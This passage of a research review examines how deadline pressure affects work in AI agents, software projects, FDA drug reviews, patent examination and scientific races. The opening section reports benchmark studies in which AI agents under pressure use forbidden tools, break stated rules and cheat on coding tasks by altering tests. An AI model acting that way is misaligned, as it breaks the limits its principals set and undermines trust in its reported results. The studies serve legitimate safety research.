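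*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025), one of the largest experiments, gave agents built on 12 models simulated tasks in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and the uncontrolled spread of AI systems. Each agent had a safe tool and a harmful one, and its instructions forbade the harmful one and explained the consequences of using it. The safe tool always returned an error. The agent could keep trying, give up, or use the forbidden tool.

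The researchers then sent up to 12 messages, each more pressing than the last. Early messages were automated notices, and later ones came from senior executives. The researchers used six kinds of pressure, including financial losses, shortages of computing resources and threats to replace the agent. In the deadline version, the time left shrank from more than six months to less than an hour, predicted losses from delay grew, and progress checks became more frequent.

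Agents used the forbidden tool in an average of 18.6 per cent of scenarios before any of these messages and 46.9 per cent with them. All six kinds of pressure increased the rate, but the size of the increase varied widely between models. OpenAI's o3 went from 2.2 to 10.5 per cent, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash went from 3.7 to 77.8 per cent. A model that behaves well in tests without pressure may therefore behave very badly under pressure.

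Part of the increase may come from the extra rounds rather than from pressure. The baseline covers one round of attempts, whereas an agent under pressure could go through 13, and a single use of the forbidden tool counted as a failure. An agent with a constant 4 per cent chance of using the tool in each round would fail about 41 per cent of the time over 13 rounds, even if it ignored every message. For some models, more than 90 per cent of the failures came immediately after a pressure message, which suggests that the messages did matter. But the comparison needs a control group of agents that receive neutral messages.

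*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) included such a control. It tested 12 models with published weights on office work in simulated organisations. In each task, the agent could fully meet its goal only by breaking a rule, for example by making a payment that still lacked a second signature. The agent had no deadline, but it was told to finish the task and reminded whenever it stopped.

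When the rule was in an internal document, pressure raised the violation rate from 32.2 to 43.6 per cent. When agents received only a neutral notice each time they stopped, the rate did not differ significantly from the unpressured rate in 23 of 24 comparisons. The urging, rather than the extra turns, therefore seems to have caused the increase. Half of the added violations came before any reminder, when agents had received only the opening instructions to finish.

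Where the rule appeared mattered more than the pressure. When the user stated the same rule in the request, agents broke it in only 4.7 per cent of unpressured runs and 8.5 per cent of pressured ones. This is worrying for safety-critical work, where many important rules are in manuals and procedures, and a manager who delegates a job may not repeat them.

*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) describes a case in which an agent had to get a traveller to Tokyo by nine in the morning, under a rule against air travel. The agent found that the fastest train would arrive five hours late. With the urgency emphasised, it booked a flight as an "exception". Without the urgency, an agent facing the same conflict reported that no permitted route was available.

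Across Jiang and Tang's experiments, agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4o followed 55 per cent of safety rules under high pressure, down from 71 per cent. Their goal success rate rose from 61 to 69 per cent, though this measure also counts goals reached by breaking rules. Jiang and Tang argue that agents trade safety for success, but goal success rose for only two of the five models and fell for the other three. Pressure therefore often made the agents less safe without making them more useful.

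Asking the GPT-4o agent to criticise its own plan did not help. Hiding signs of urgency from the part of the system that makes the plan helped somewhat, reducing Gemini 2.5 Pro's loss of compliance from 22 percentage points to 13. Jiang and Tang consider their results a lower bound because real deployments have higher stakes, but this is a guess. An agent might be more careful when real money is involved, or might behave better if it detects that it is in an experiment.

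Ignorance of the rules explains few of these failures. When Sehwag and colleagues asked the models about the harmful tool, the models identified it as off limits more than 99 per cent of the time. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, 98.3 per cent of the violations of document rules under pressure came after the agent had seen the rule. Li (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, set agents performance targets and found that some models later judged their own conduct unethical.

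Pressure may also make an AI system's ordinary work worse. In *Do Influence Tactics Matter?*, Deaconu, Gupta and colleagues (2026) generated about 180,000 pieces of code with five models, varying only the wording that introduced each task. The code was less correct and less secure when the prompt made demands or threatened "very negative consequences" than when it made a plain request. The prompts mentioned no deadline, and the models were small or fairly old, so the results are weak evidence of how a leading model of late 2026 would react to a tight schedule.

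Ozer and Nti (2026) tested more recent models in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*. They wrote 20 small programming tasks, each with five tests, one of which contradicted the written specification, so no correct program could pass all five. They counted an agent as cheating if it altered the tests or wrote its program to fit the faulty one. Some agents worked without pressure, while others read that they had failed repeatedly and were criticized for it, or read that they faced a shutdown.

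Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86 per cent of its attempts, although it had chosen no shortcuts in 200 hypothetical dilemmas. Hypothetical questions are evidently a poor substitute for observing how a model behaves under pressure.

Ozer and Nti registered their hypotheses in advance, and the effect of pressure was not significant after they corrected for multiple tests. Looking at the data afterwards, they noticed that repeated failure raised cheating from 68 to 86 per cent among the three models that cheated, while the threat of shutdown made no difference. These patterns need a fresh test because they were not among the registered hypotheses. Telling agents that a human auditor would review every change reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating from 97 to 75 per cent but hardly affected the other two models. Making shortcuts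 easier to detect, which Austin's model supports for human developers, may therefore work on some AI systems and not on others.

Changing the instructions had a much larger effect. Ozer and Nti added a short passage saying that the specification took priority over the tests, and that it was acceptable to leave a test failing and report the conflict. They then ran another 280 attempts with seven models, with half of the attempts under the pressure of repeated failure, and no agent cheated. However, the passage described the exact conflict the agents were about to meet, and managers of real projects can seldom foresee a problem so precisely. Still, the agents had cheated most when passing every test was the only acceptable outcome under their instructions. Their position was much like that of Austin's developers, who have no honest option when the date cannot move.

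## Records of finished software projects

Company records cover more of a project than experiments do, usually until a customer accepts the product. They also come from people whose pay and reputation depended on the result. But nobody assigned the deadlines at random. A client may press hardest on a project that already looks troubled, or on one that looks easy.

Cancelled projects tend to be missing from the records because they have no completion date. In one experiment reviewed by Kuutila and colleagues, people under high time pressure were more willing to abandon a failing software project. If real managers behave the same way, pressure removes some of the worst projects from the records, which makes hurried projects as a group look better than they are.

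### What the studies agree on

Kuutila and colleagues screened 5,414 sources to select their 102 papers, but only a small share directly test whether pressure helps. Twelve are experiments and another 12 analyse company data on many projects. The rest include surveys, simulations and case studies. For their summary, the reviewers counted only papers that measured actual outcomes and tested them statistically. On efficiency, seven results favoured pressure, two showed that it helped up to a point, and two showed that it did harm. On quality, nine papers reported a loss and three reported a gain.

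Counting papers this way gives as much weight to a result that could easily be chance as to a strong one. But a closer look strengthens the case that quality suffers. All three papers that found a gain are also among the nine that found a loss, because their results differed between measures or kinds of pressure. In two of the three, the gain was so small that chance would produce one at least as large more than nine times in ten. However, Kuutila and colleagues acknowledge that studies that find no effect are less likely to be published.

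The company records conflict more than the totals suggest. Mukhopadhyay and Kekre found that, in 58 projects that made software for industrial process control, schedule pressure was associated with less total effort (p = 0.0001). Langer and colleagues found that it was associated with higher costs and less satisfied clients, even after allowing for project size (p < 0.01 for both). Kuutila and colleagues wrote to Langer's team to ask why and got no reply. Hale and colleagues expected hurried projects to have more defects, but their data did not support this. Cataldo found 47 per cent more defects at the highest level of pressure than at the lowest, but measured pressure by how many tasks ran at once, not by how tight the deadline was.

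Basten (2017), in *The Role of Time Pressure in Software Projects*, found the same problem in a smaller set of 13 studies, most of which did not define time pressure. Basten argues that researchers should reconcile the definitions before combining results, which is also a fair objection to the count by Kuutila and colleagues.

Some of the conflict may depend on how teams respond to the pressure. According to DX's *Time Pressure in Software Development*, a newsletter summary of a later article from the same Finnish university, teams that meet a date through overtime stay efficient but wear themselves out, while teams that take shortcuts lose efficiency to rework. The costs may also fall outside a project's own records. In a case study at a telecom company, budget pressure prevented a proper company-wide solution to a technical problem. To protect their own budgets, at least 12 teams each applied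 the same cheap patch, so the company paid for it repeatedly.

### Cutting the budget and cutting the date

Nan and Harter (2009), in *Impact of Budget and Schedule Pressure on Software Development Cycle Time*, separated budget pressure from schedule pressure, which most studies combine. They used records from a technology firm with a turnover of about $25 billion a year. According to *Hva skjer når budsjett eller leveransedato presses?*, a note from the Norwegian research institute Simula, the sample was 66 projects, and pressure was the percentage that the client had negotiated off the team's own estimate of the budget or the time needed.

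Nan and Harter then compared how much time and work projects took, controlling for the size, complexity and quality of the software and the maturity of the development process. Budget pressure had a U-shaped effect. Projects took less time and work as the budget cut approached 10 per cent, did not improve further between 10 and 25 per cent, and took steadily more of both beyond that. The shorter duration is the more interesting result, because a team with less money works fewer hours partly by definition. The 10 and 25 per cent marks come from one firm, and Simula expects them to be lower for more complicated work.

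Schedule pressure had no significant U-shaped effect, but it is less clear whether it had any effect at all. Simula reports no measurable effect, while Kuutila and colleagues read the same regression as showing that projects with more schedule pressure were shorter and took less work. The disagreement may come from overinterpreting the coefficient on pressure, which gives the slope only at zero pressure if the model also includes pressure squared.

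Nan and Harter suspect that the clients' involvement cancelled out the potential benefit of a tighter deadline, perhaps because a team waiting for a client's decision can't speed up. Simula adds that managers added people to the projects under the most pressure, which offset the harm. This contradicts Brooks's law, which says that adding people to a late software project makes it later, though Brooks himself called the law an outrageous simplification.

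The study provides little evidence about whether pressure makes software worse, because controlling for quality removes any effect that works through quality. If a team under pressure saves a month by testing less and delivers twice as many faults, the model in effect compares it with an equally faulty project that wasn't under pressure. Kuutila and colleagues found simple correlations between pressure and quality in the appendix, but these had opposite signs for budget and schedule pressure and didn't control for other factors.

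An earlier study at a smaller firm, *The Impact of Schedule Pressure on Software Development* (Nan, Harter and Thomas, 2003), did find a U-shape for schedule pressure, using records from 1984 to 1994. Projects were shortest when managers had cut the team's estimate by 55 per cent, and took the least work when they had cut it by 74 per cent. By these figures, a manager whose team asks for 12 months should allow about five to finish soonest, or about three to use the least labour. This is hard to believe. The sample was small, and a curve fitted to a few projects can easily have its lowest point where there is hardly any data.

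Nan and colleagues also found no significant effect on quality, and concluded that managers can tighten schedules without harming it. Their sample was small and could easily have missed any harm. They measured quality as lines of code per defect found in final testing, so a team that tested less would have scored better.

### Releasing often

For more than a decade, the DORA research programme, now part of Google Cloud, has surveyed people who build software. It is known for finding that teams that release more often also tend to have fewer failed changes, which seems to contradict the idea that speed lowers quality.

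Nearly 5,000 people answered the survey for DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025). DORA measures "throughput" by how long a finished change takes to reach users, how often the team releases, and how quickly it recovers from a failed release. "Instability" combines the share of changes that degrade the service and need repair with the share of releases that are unplanned fixes. DORA sorted the respondents into seven groups. About 40 per cent were in the two groups that did well on both throughput and stability, and DORA concludes that the trade-off between them is a myth.

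That claim is too strong. The two groups show that speed and stability are compatible, but another 15 per cent of respondents worked in slow but stable teams. None of the groups shows what happens when a particular team has to hurry. A practised typist is faster and more accurate than a beginner, but both will make more mistakes when told to type faster.

Arithmetic may explain part of the link between frequent releases and fewer failures. Suppose two firms each make 1,000 changes a year, and each change has a 1 per cent chance of being faulty. One firm releases its changes in batches of 50, and the other releases them one at a time.

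| | 20 releases of 50 changes | 1,000 releases of one change |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes expected | 10 | 10 |
| Share of releases that fail | 39.5% | 1% |
| Failed releases expected | 8 | 10 |
| Changes to search after a failure | 50 | 1 |

The code is equally faulty in both firms, but the failure rate is almost 40 per cent in one and 1 per cent in the other.

Small releases also have advantages. When a release with a single change fails, the developers know where to look. Automated tests run the same checks on every release, however busy people are, so someone would have to skip them deliberately. If the team can restore the previous version within minutes, a fault affects fewer users for less time. Gene Kim, who worked on the early surveys, recalls in the foreword to the 2025 report that releases used to involve hundreds of error-prone manual steps, and that firms dared to make them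 only once a year.

These findings don't show that deadlines are harmless, because frequent releases are not the same as deadline pressure. A team that releases every day can hold back an unfinished feature until the next day with little consequence, while a team that releases once a year has to ship it unfinished or make customers wait another 12 months. Frequent releases may therefore relieve pressure, but they can also add to it. In one case study reviewed by Kuutila and colleagues, rapid releases pushed testing closer to the deadline.

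DORA's groups can't show whether deadline pressure degrades the work, because none of the eight factors used to form them measures whether people had enough time. A firm with money and skilled engineers can have good automated tests, frequent releases and realistic deadlines all at once. In that case, some of the benefit attributed to frequent releases would come from the money.

### More code from AI tools

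AI coding tools can speed up coding without any change to the deadline. In its 2024 survey, DORA estimated that a 25 per cent increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5 per cent less throughput and 7.2 per cent more instability. By 2025, when 90 per cent of respondents used AI at work, greater use was associated with higher throughput, but still with more instability. DORA also found no sign that AI users suffered less from instability, as they might if AI let them repair faults very quickly.

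Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget he wasn't surprised that throughput improved first, because there is always pressure to move faster and stability comes second. AI may add to that pressure. One developer DORA interviewed said managers now expected more features in less time and had set a hard deadline. The survey therefore can't separate the effect of the tools from that of the higher expectations that came with them.

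The answers are also people's own estimates, which can be badly wrong. DORA cites an experiment by the research group METR in which AI tools slowed developers by 19 per cent, though the developers believed they were 20 per cent more efficient. The survey is already dated, because 61 per cent of respondents in mid-2025 had never used an AI agent that works without direct supervision.

Later evidence supports the same conclusion, though much of it is second-hand or comes from firms with something to sell. DORA published a report on the financial return from AI in May 2026. According to the blog post *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), the share of failed changes in the report's model rises from 5 to 6 per cent after a firm adopts AI. The number of failures grows faster if the firm also makes more changes. If it goes from 1,000 changes a month with 5 per cent failing to 2,000 with 6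 per cent failing, its failures rise from 50 to 120. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that Spotify responded to its increase in changes by revising its testing, monitoring and ability to undo releases.

*5 key takeaways from the 2026 State of Software Delivery* (Powell and Schmitt, 2026) draws on logs of more than 28 million automated runs rather than on opinions. Powell and Schmitt work for CircleCI, which sells tools for building and testing software. Average throughput rose by 59 per cent, but the top teams made almost all of the gain. Many others wrote more code without getting more of it to customers. This is roughly what one would expect if review and testing, rather than writing code, now limit the pace.

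### Products that nobody can roll back

The failure rates in these surveys would be alarming in a medical device. About 38 per cent of DORA's respondents said that more than 16 per cent of their changes degraded the service and needed repair, and only 21 per cent usually restored service within an hour. A music service can tolerate such failures, but a pacemaker manufacturer can't rely on patients to find its faults. Its engineers can still adopt some of the same habits, such as combining and testing small changes every day, while releasing the result only once a year. They would quickly find the faults they thought to test for, but not those that appear only in real use.

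Some company records come from firms with unusually disciplined processes, which are probably closer to those used in safety-critical work. Agrawal and Chari, whose study Kuutila and colleagues reviewed, looked at projects at the top level of the Capability Maturity Model, a five-level scale of how well a firm controls its development. Schedule pressure was associated with less effort (p = 0.065) and lower quality, but the drop in quality was well within the range of chance (p = 0.4). Good processes may have protected quality, or the study may have been unable to detect the loss.

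Time pressure may also produce some kinds of fault more than others. A root-cause analysis at another telecom company attributed 40 per cent of all defects to time pressure, but the share was 17 per cent for missing or wrong functions and 70 per cent for incorrect or inefficient algorithms. These are after-the-fact judgements from one company. If the pattern holds more widely, it is worrying for safety-critical software, because users notice a missing button at once but may trust a wrongly calculated dose for months. The ability to undo a release is little help until someone notices the fault.

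## Official deadlines: drug reviews and patents

When a law or an agency sets a deadline for every case of the same kind, reverse causation is less of a concern than when a client negotiates a deadline for a single software project. Drug regulators and patent offices also keep dated records of many similar decisions, so they are good places to look for natural experiments. The people under pressure there are mostly reviewers, who check other people's work. The records can show what happens when a safety check has to finish by a certain date, but not how a deadline affects the chemists or engineers whose work the reviewers check.

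### The review clock

In the 1970s and 1980s, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no time limit for reviewing a new medicine, and critics complained that it was too slow. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies pay fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers. In return, the agency commits to a timetable that starts on the day a company submits its application.

*Deadline Effects in Regulatory Drug Review* (Carpenter, Bowers and colleagues, 2007) reports that the FDA was to act within six months on 90 per cent of "priority" drugs, which promise a significant improvement over existing treatments, and within 12 months on 90 per cent of "standard" drugs. Congress cut the standard period to 10 months in 1997 and phased in the change by 2002. The law expires every five years unless Congress renews it, so the FDA risked losing the fees that paid for its new staff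 if it missed its targets.

The targets are based on how many reviews finish on time, so a review that ends a day late counts the same as one that ends a year late. The FDA therefore has a strong reason to hurry just before a deadline and a much weaker one just after it. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, said in Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* that missing a date mainly hurts the agency's reputation, because investors, analysts and patient groups all start to complain.

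Reviewers can meet the deadline without approving the drug, though. If they are not satisfied, they can send the application back to the company, which can try again in a second "review cycle". Anyone who argues that the deadline causes bad approvals therefore has to explain why reviewers who are short of time don't take this safe option.

### Bunching before the date

If a deadline changes when people finish, decisions pile up just before it and thin out just after, a pattern researchers call bunching. To detect it in drug reviews, they take the drugs still awaiting approval at the start of a given month of review and calculate the share that the FDA approves during that month. They compare this with the share before the law, when no deadline fell in the sixth month.

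Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, did this for 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. After the law took effect, a priority drug still waiting in its sixth month was about 17 times as likely to win approval that month as before the law, after adjustment for staffing and other factors. The ratio was only 2.1 for the fourth month and 1.5 for the eighth. (The paper describes these ratios as relative to a general baseline. But its figures for the periods before and after the law are reciprocals of each other, so they must compare the same month in the two periods.)

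The pattern doesn't fit the theory perfectly, because the ratio was still 11 in the seventh month and nearly 10 in the ninth. Standard drugs provide clearer evidence. Their approvals peaked in month 12 under the 12-month deadline, then jumped in month 10 after Congress shortened it, a change that is hard to explain except by the deadline.

Bunching is good evidence that a deadline changes when reviewers make decisions, but it doesn't show whether the quality of those decisions changes. It also makes it harder to compare drugs decided before and after the deadline. Researchers prefer to make such comparisons when chance determines which side of the cut-off each case falls on, but here the reviewers determined it. They may have hurried the drugs that looked safest or that patients wanted most, and left the difficult ones until later.

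### Eleven withdrawals

Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn studied how drugs approved near their review deadlines fared afterward in a 2008 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. According to Harvard Magazine, they found that a new drug was 3.4 times as likely to win approval in the last two months before its deadline as at any other time. Drugs approved in those two months were three times as likely as others to leave the market later. They were also two to seven times as likely to receive a new boxed warning, the most serious kind on a drug's label, and twice as likely to have a dosage form discontinued.

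FDA officials disputed the findings, and the agency released its own count of withdrawals and warnings up to the end of 2007 for 314 new drugs submitted between 1993 and 2004.

| | Deadline approvals | All other approvals | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs | 88 | 226 | |
| Withdrawn for safety | 5 (5.7%) | 6 (2.7%) | 0.19 |
| New boxed warning | 10 (11.4%) | 19 (8.4%) | 0.395 |

The odds of withdrawal are the number of drugs withdrawn divided by the number that stayed on the market. Comparing the two groups gives

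odds ratio = (5 ÷ 83) ÷ (6 ÷ 220) = 2.2

Even by the regulator's own count, the odds were about twice as high for deadline approvals. For boxed warnings, the odds ratio is 1.4. Given the p-values, either gap could easily be due to chance.

But 11 withdrawals are too few to rule out serious harm. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the odds ratio of withdrawal runs from about 0.7 to 7.4, which includes both a modest benefit from deadlines and the tripling that Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported. If deadlines did triple the rate of withdrawal, a study of this size would fail to detect the effect about half the time.

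The result also depends heavily on how individual drugs are classified. If one withdrawn drug moved from the deadline group to the other, the odds ratio would fall to 1.5. If one moved the opposite way, the ratio would rise to 3.2, and moving a second would make the difference statistically significant. Some cases are borderline. The FDA approved Baycol, a cholesterol drug, 12 months to the day after receiving the application, and the painkiller Bextra 10 months to the day.

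The FDA approved all five withdrawn drugs in the deadline group, including Vioxx, within three days of their review deadlines. It also approved Avandia and Actos, two diabetes drugs that are not on its list of withdrawals, on the last day. Without a count of how many sound drugs were approved equally close to their deadlines, we can conclude little from these five.

There are also fewer separate warnings than the table shows. Two of the ten in the deadline group are for forms of one antibiotic, Trovan, which were approved on the same day and received their warnings on the same day. Avandia and Actos also received their warnings on the same day as each other.

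The comparison group is a poor guide to what an unhurried review would have achieved, because it combines very quick approvals with drugs the FDA had already sent back. Of its six withdrawn drugs, four had needed more than one review cycle, while Orlaam, a treatment for opioid addiction, was approved in 18 days.

### A larger sample and a possible mechanism

The 2012 paper extended the analysis to 337 drugs. It compared drugs for the same disease and adjusted for priority status, year, the company's experience and the number of earlier drugs for that disease. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new boxed warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. Both results were statistically significant.

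The estimate for withdrawals is still very imprecise, with a 95 per cent interval of about 1.5 to 32, calculated from the published standard error. It also can't be compared directly with the 2.2 from the FDA's table, because Carpenter and colleagues included withdrawals in foreign countries and compared drugs within disease groups, which tends to give larger odds ratios than a raw count. Safety alerts are a better guide because they are more common than withdrawals. They were about 70 per cent more frequent for deadline approvals.

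Several further checks support the finding. Carpenter and colleagues matched deadline approvals with similar drugs, and compared them with drugs approved in the equivalent months before the law. They found no statistically significant result in the opposite direction in any check, but they acknowledge that results varied somewhat with the method and that an unmeasured difference between the drugs could still explain them.

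They suspect that the harm comes from the last stage of the review, when reviewers consult outside advisers and settle the wording of the label. In a 2003 survey by the US health department's inspector general, FDA staff worried that deadlines encouraged a rush to finalise labels. This could explain why reviewers approve a drug at the deadline instead of sending it back. They may already have decided, correctly, that the drug should be available, but have too little time left to work out the right dose or who should not take it.

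### The December rush

Regulators also seem to hurry when no rule requires it. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) examined approvals in the United States, Europe and Asia since 1980. December accounted for 15 per cent of approvals in the United States and 21 per cent elsewhere, compared with the 8 per cent that an even spread would give. Approvals also rose in the last third of each month. They rose before Thanksgiving only in the United States, and before Lunar New Year only in Asia.

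The FDA's financial year ends in September, so budget targets can't explain a peak in December. Cohen and colleagues think reviewers want to finish pending work before the new year. Reviewers may choose approval over rejection because people judge agencies by how many drugs they approve, whereas any harm appears years later.

In the US, drugs approved in December had about 20 per cent more reports of adverse effects than other drugs for the same disease approved in the same year. The difference remained after adjustment for market size, which was needed because drugs taken by more people gather more reports. The December drugs were also no more novel in their chemistry or biological targets. They had even more reports per drug in years when an unusually large share of approvals fell in December.

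One of their checks, however, raises doubts about their conclusion. For US drugs with known application dates, Cohen and colleagues worked out when each decision was due. Drugs due in December had no more adverse reports than the rest, which they take as evidence that companies do not time risky applications to exploit the rush. But if deciding in December makes reviews worse, drugs due then should have at least slightly more adverse reports, because more of them would be decided that month. The sample may have been too small to detect such a diluted effect, or reviewers may choose which drugs to finish in December in ways that the adjustments do not account for.

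The effect of formal deadlines also remains in dispute. Cohen and colleagues cite Schick and colleagues (2017) as evidence that the 2008 study's findings are not robust. Schick's team included two of the officials who had challenged the 2008 study.

### Patent examiners with fewer hours

A wrongly granted patent rarely endangers anyone directly, but researchers can test the effects of deadline pressure much more rigorously at patent offices. The US office receives 300,000 to 500,000 applications a year, and supervisors generally assign them to examiners at random within each field.

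A patent examiner searches earlier patents and publications to decide whether an invention is new and not obvious. The law presumes that an application is valid, so an examiner who finds no grounds for rejection must grant it. The time allowed for an examination depends on the field and the examiner's pay grade, and each promotion cuts it by 10 to 15 per cent. In artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, the allowance falls from 45.1 hours at grade GS-7 to 23.4 hours at GS-14.

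Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed about 9,000 examiners through 1.4 million applications. They compared each examiner's grant rate at different grades, so personal differences between senior and junior staff do not distort the result. As the time allowed per application roughly halved, the share of applications granted rose by 9 to 19 percentage points, depending on the method. The average grant rate over the whole period was 68 per cent.

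Promotion also brings experience and, at the top, less supervision. But experience seems to lower grant rates, because examiners granted more patents immediately after a promotion and then gradually fewer as they stayed at the new grade. Grant rates also rose at the lower grades, where supervisors still had to sign off every decision. Rejections for obviousness, which take the most work, declined most consistently. These patterns suggest a shortage of time. However, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) call separating promotion from experience "a very challenging statistical exercise", especially at the lower grades, where examiners move up quickly.

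They also tried to measure whether the extra patents were worse. Owners were less likely to renew patents that examiners had granted at higher grades, and the estimated gap after eight years was 42 percentage points between GS-7 and GS-14. The extra grants alone can't explain a gap that large. They would make up only about a quarter of the patents granted at GS-14, so even if owners abandoned every one, the renewal rate would fall by about a quarter. Either examiners with less time issued worse patents in general, or something besides time changed with grade.

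### A quota every two weeks

Patent examiners must also earn a set number of credits in each two-week period. *Deadlines Versus Continuous Incentives* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2024) studies a 2011 reform that added small bonuses for reducing the average number of days per case. The share of first reviews that senior examiners completed on the last day of the period fell from 42 per cent before the reform to 21 per cent after it.

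| First review completed | Last day, 2008–2010 | Earlier, 2008–2010 | Last day, 2012–2014 | Earlier, 2012–2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed at first review | 5% | 23% | 18% | 18% |
| Allowed in the end | 74% | 78% | 81% | 81% |
| Days from first review to final decision | 333 | 252 | 262 | 240 |
| Final decision apparently wrong | 33% | 32% | 29% | 29% |

Before the reform, examiners at the deadline rejected more applications, whereas examiners with fewer hours per case granted more. Frakes and Wasserman explain the difference by noting that a first rejection is not final. An examiner who has run out of time can send a weak "shotgun" rejection, collect the credit and review the application properly when the applicant replies, but cannot correct a hasty grant in this way.

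To judge accuracy, the researchers checked whether the European Patent Office, which spends more on each application, had reached the same decision about the same invention. Only about a third of the applications had a European counterpart. Among those, last-minute first reviews led to hardly any more wrong final decisions, but they did create rework, lengthening cases by 81 days on average.

After the reform, the differences between last-day and earlier reviews disappeared or shrank. Senior examiners' cases also became faster relative to those of junior examiners, who had less control over when they received credit. Accuracy did not fall, although the new bonuses rewarded speed even more than the old quota had. The damage therefore seems to have come more from a fixed date that encouraged people to put work off than from pressure to be quick.

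### Harder cases near the deadline

*Deadlines, Workflows, Task Sorting, and Work Quality* (Balasubramanian, Lee and Sivadasan, 2018) found that patent filings also cluster around the end of the month. Month-end applications were more complex than others, and the quality of the work was lower. The study covered thousands of firms over several decades, according to Lab Manager's *Rushing to Complete Work on Deadline Could Mean More Mistakes*.

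Time pressure could explain the lower quality, but so could complexity. A complicated application takes longer to write, so it is more likely to be unfinished near the end of the month, and it offers more opportunities for mistakes. In Drexel LeBow's *How Deadlines Affect Overall Work Quality*, Lee says the team was the first to document this sorting of complex tasks towards deadlines. If such sorting is common, simply comparing work done near a deadline with work done earlier will exaggerate the effect of haste.

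Frakes and Wasserman found some sorting in the patent office as well. Before the reform, examiners tended to leave broader applications until late in the two weeks. But adjusting for the number and length of the claims hardly changed the pattern of rejections, so Frakes and Wasserman consider the sorting modest. This is reasonable, though the length of a claim is a crude measure of difficulty, because an examiner who has read an application can recognise a close call that a word count would miss.

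Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn looked for signs that drugs with deadline approvals had been riskier from the start. They found that these drugs were no more likely to be the first of their class, to treat diseases that often put people in hospital, or to have gone before an advisory committee. The committee finding is ambiguous because the FDA tends to consult committees about challenging applications, so fewer meetings could mean that the drugs were easier to review. Yet the 2012 paper suggests that a lack of meetings is a sign of haste. In that paper, deadline approvals had fewer committee reviews, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of two models.

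The study of promotions deals with this problem best. An examiner's grade depends on their career and not on the application they receive, so examiners with less time should not get harder cases. As a check, Frakes and Wasserman looked at whether the applicants were large or small organisations, which examiners cannot influence. The mix barely changed from GS-11 upwards, as would be expected if applications were assigned at random. The study is therefore fairly strong evidence that reviewers with less time approve more applications, although it covers patents and not medicines.

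### Earlier treatment and more mistakes

Even if the clock does cause some bad approvals, it may still save lives by making good drugs available sooner. The two effects can be compared roughly:

lives saved by earlier access > added chance of a dangerous approval × lives lost to such a drug

Suppose a review deadline gets a drug that prevents 300 deaths a year approved four months sooner, saving 100 lives. Suppose it also adds three percentage points, about the gap in the FDA's table, to the chance that the FDA will later have to withdraw the drug. The deadline then does more good than harm unless a drug that has to be withdrawn kills more than about 3,300 people first (100 ÷ 0.03). For a new painkiller that works no better than existing ones, earlier access saves almost nobody, so even a small added risk is too much. These numbers are invented, except for the three points, but they show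 why one answer is unlikely to suit every drug.

Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed December reviews cause at least 1,400 deaths a year in the United States and the European Union. They multiply 77 December approvals a year by about 1,200 adverse reports per drug, attribute an extra 20 per cent to rushing, and assume that 7.6 per cent of the extra reports are deaths. Less cautious assumptions raise the total to 9,000. A report records only a suspicion that a drug caused a death, and many real cases go unreported, so the figure could be too high or too low. The benefit of faster approval is harder to count, because adverse reports don't include patients who died while a useful drug was awaiting approval. Cohen and colleagues accept that hurried reviews could even improve public health if regulators are generally too cautious.

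The 1992 law brought money as well as deadlines. Staff at the FDA's drug review centre rose from 1,041 in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, and more reviewers could have shortened the wait even without deadlines. Carpenter told Harvard Magazine that Congress should rely more on staffing. Medicines can also reach patients sooner because of changes outside the review, as when vaccine developers overlap stages of their work.

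Whatever the right level of caution, regulators have little reason to be less cautious in December than in January. Cohen and colleagues suggest limiting how many drugs a regulator may approve in one month, or holding year-end approvals for a second review in early January. Holding approvals would delay a useful drug by only a few weeks.

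## Races to publish or build first

Unlike drug reviewers and patent examiners, competitors in a race have no set deadline, and they often can't tell how close a rival is, or whether there is one. Scientists who compete to publish a discovery have left detailed records of such races, but most of the evidence on races to build a dangerous technology is theoretical.

### Why scientists would rush their best projects

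Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, modelled two scientists working on the same problem in secret. Each first decides how much to invest in getting the project started, and more investment makes a successful start more likely. A scientist who succeeds then chooses how long to work before publishing. Each extra month improves the result, though by less than the month before, and makes it more likely that the other scientist will publish first. The scientist picks the time m that gives the highest value of

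exp(−rm) × P × Q(m) × [π × F + (1 − π) × S]

- Q(m) is the quality reached after working for time m, as a share of the best achievable.
- P is the project's potential, meaning the credit that a perfect solution would earn.
- π is the probability of publishing first, which falls as m rises. F and S are the shares of credit for coming first and second.
- r is the discount rate, because a reward is worth less the later it comes.

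Another month of work raises quality (Q) and lowers expected credit (π). The scientist should publish once the percentage gain in quality from another month is smaller than the percentage loss in expected credit plus the small loss from the delay itself. That point comes sooner when being first earns much more credit than being second, when rivals tend to start at about the same time, and when there is likely to be a rival.

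The model predicts the most hurried work on the most important questions, because those questions attract more competition. When a project's potential, P, is high, both scientists invest more in getting started. Each is then more likely to face a rival, so both publish sooner. Potential has no direct effect on timing. Doubling P doubles the reward for publishing now and the reward for publishing later, so a scientist without rivals would spend as long on an obscure protein as on an important one.

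This requires that scientists agree on which questions are important and that quality come from steady effort. If quality came mainly from lucky breakthroughs, publishing a few months earlier might reduce it very little.

### The test on protein structures

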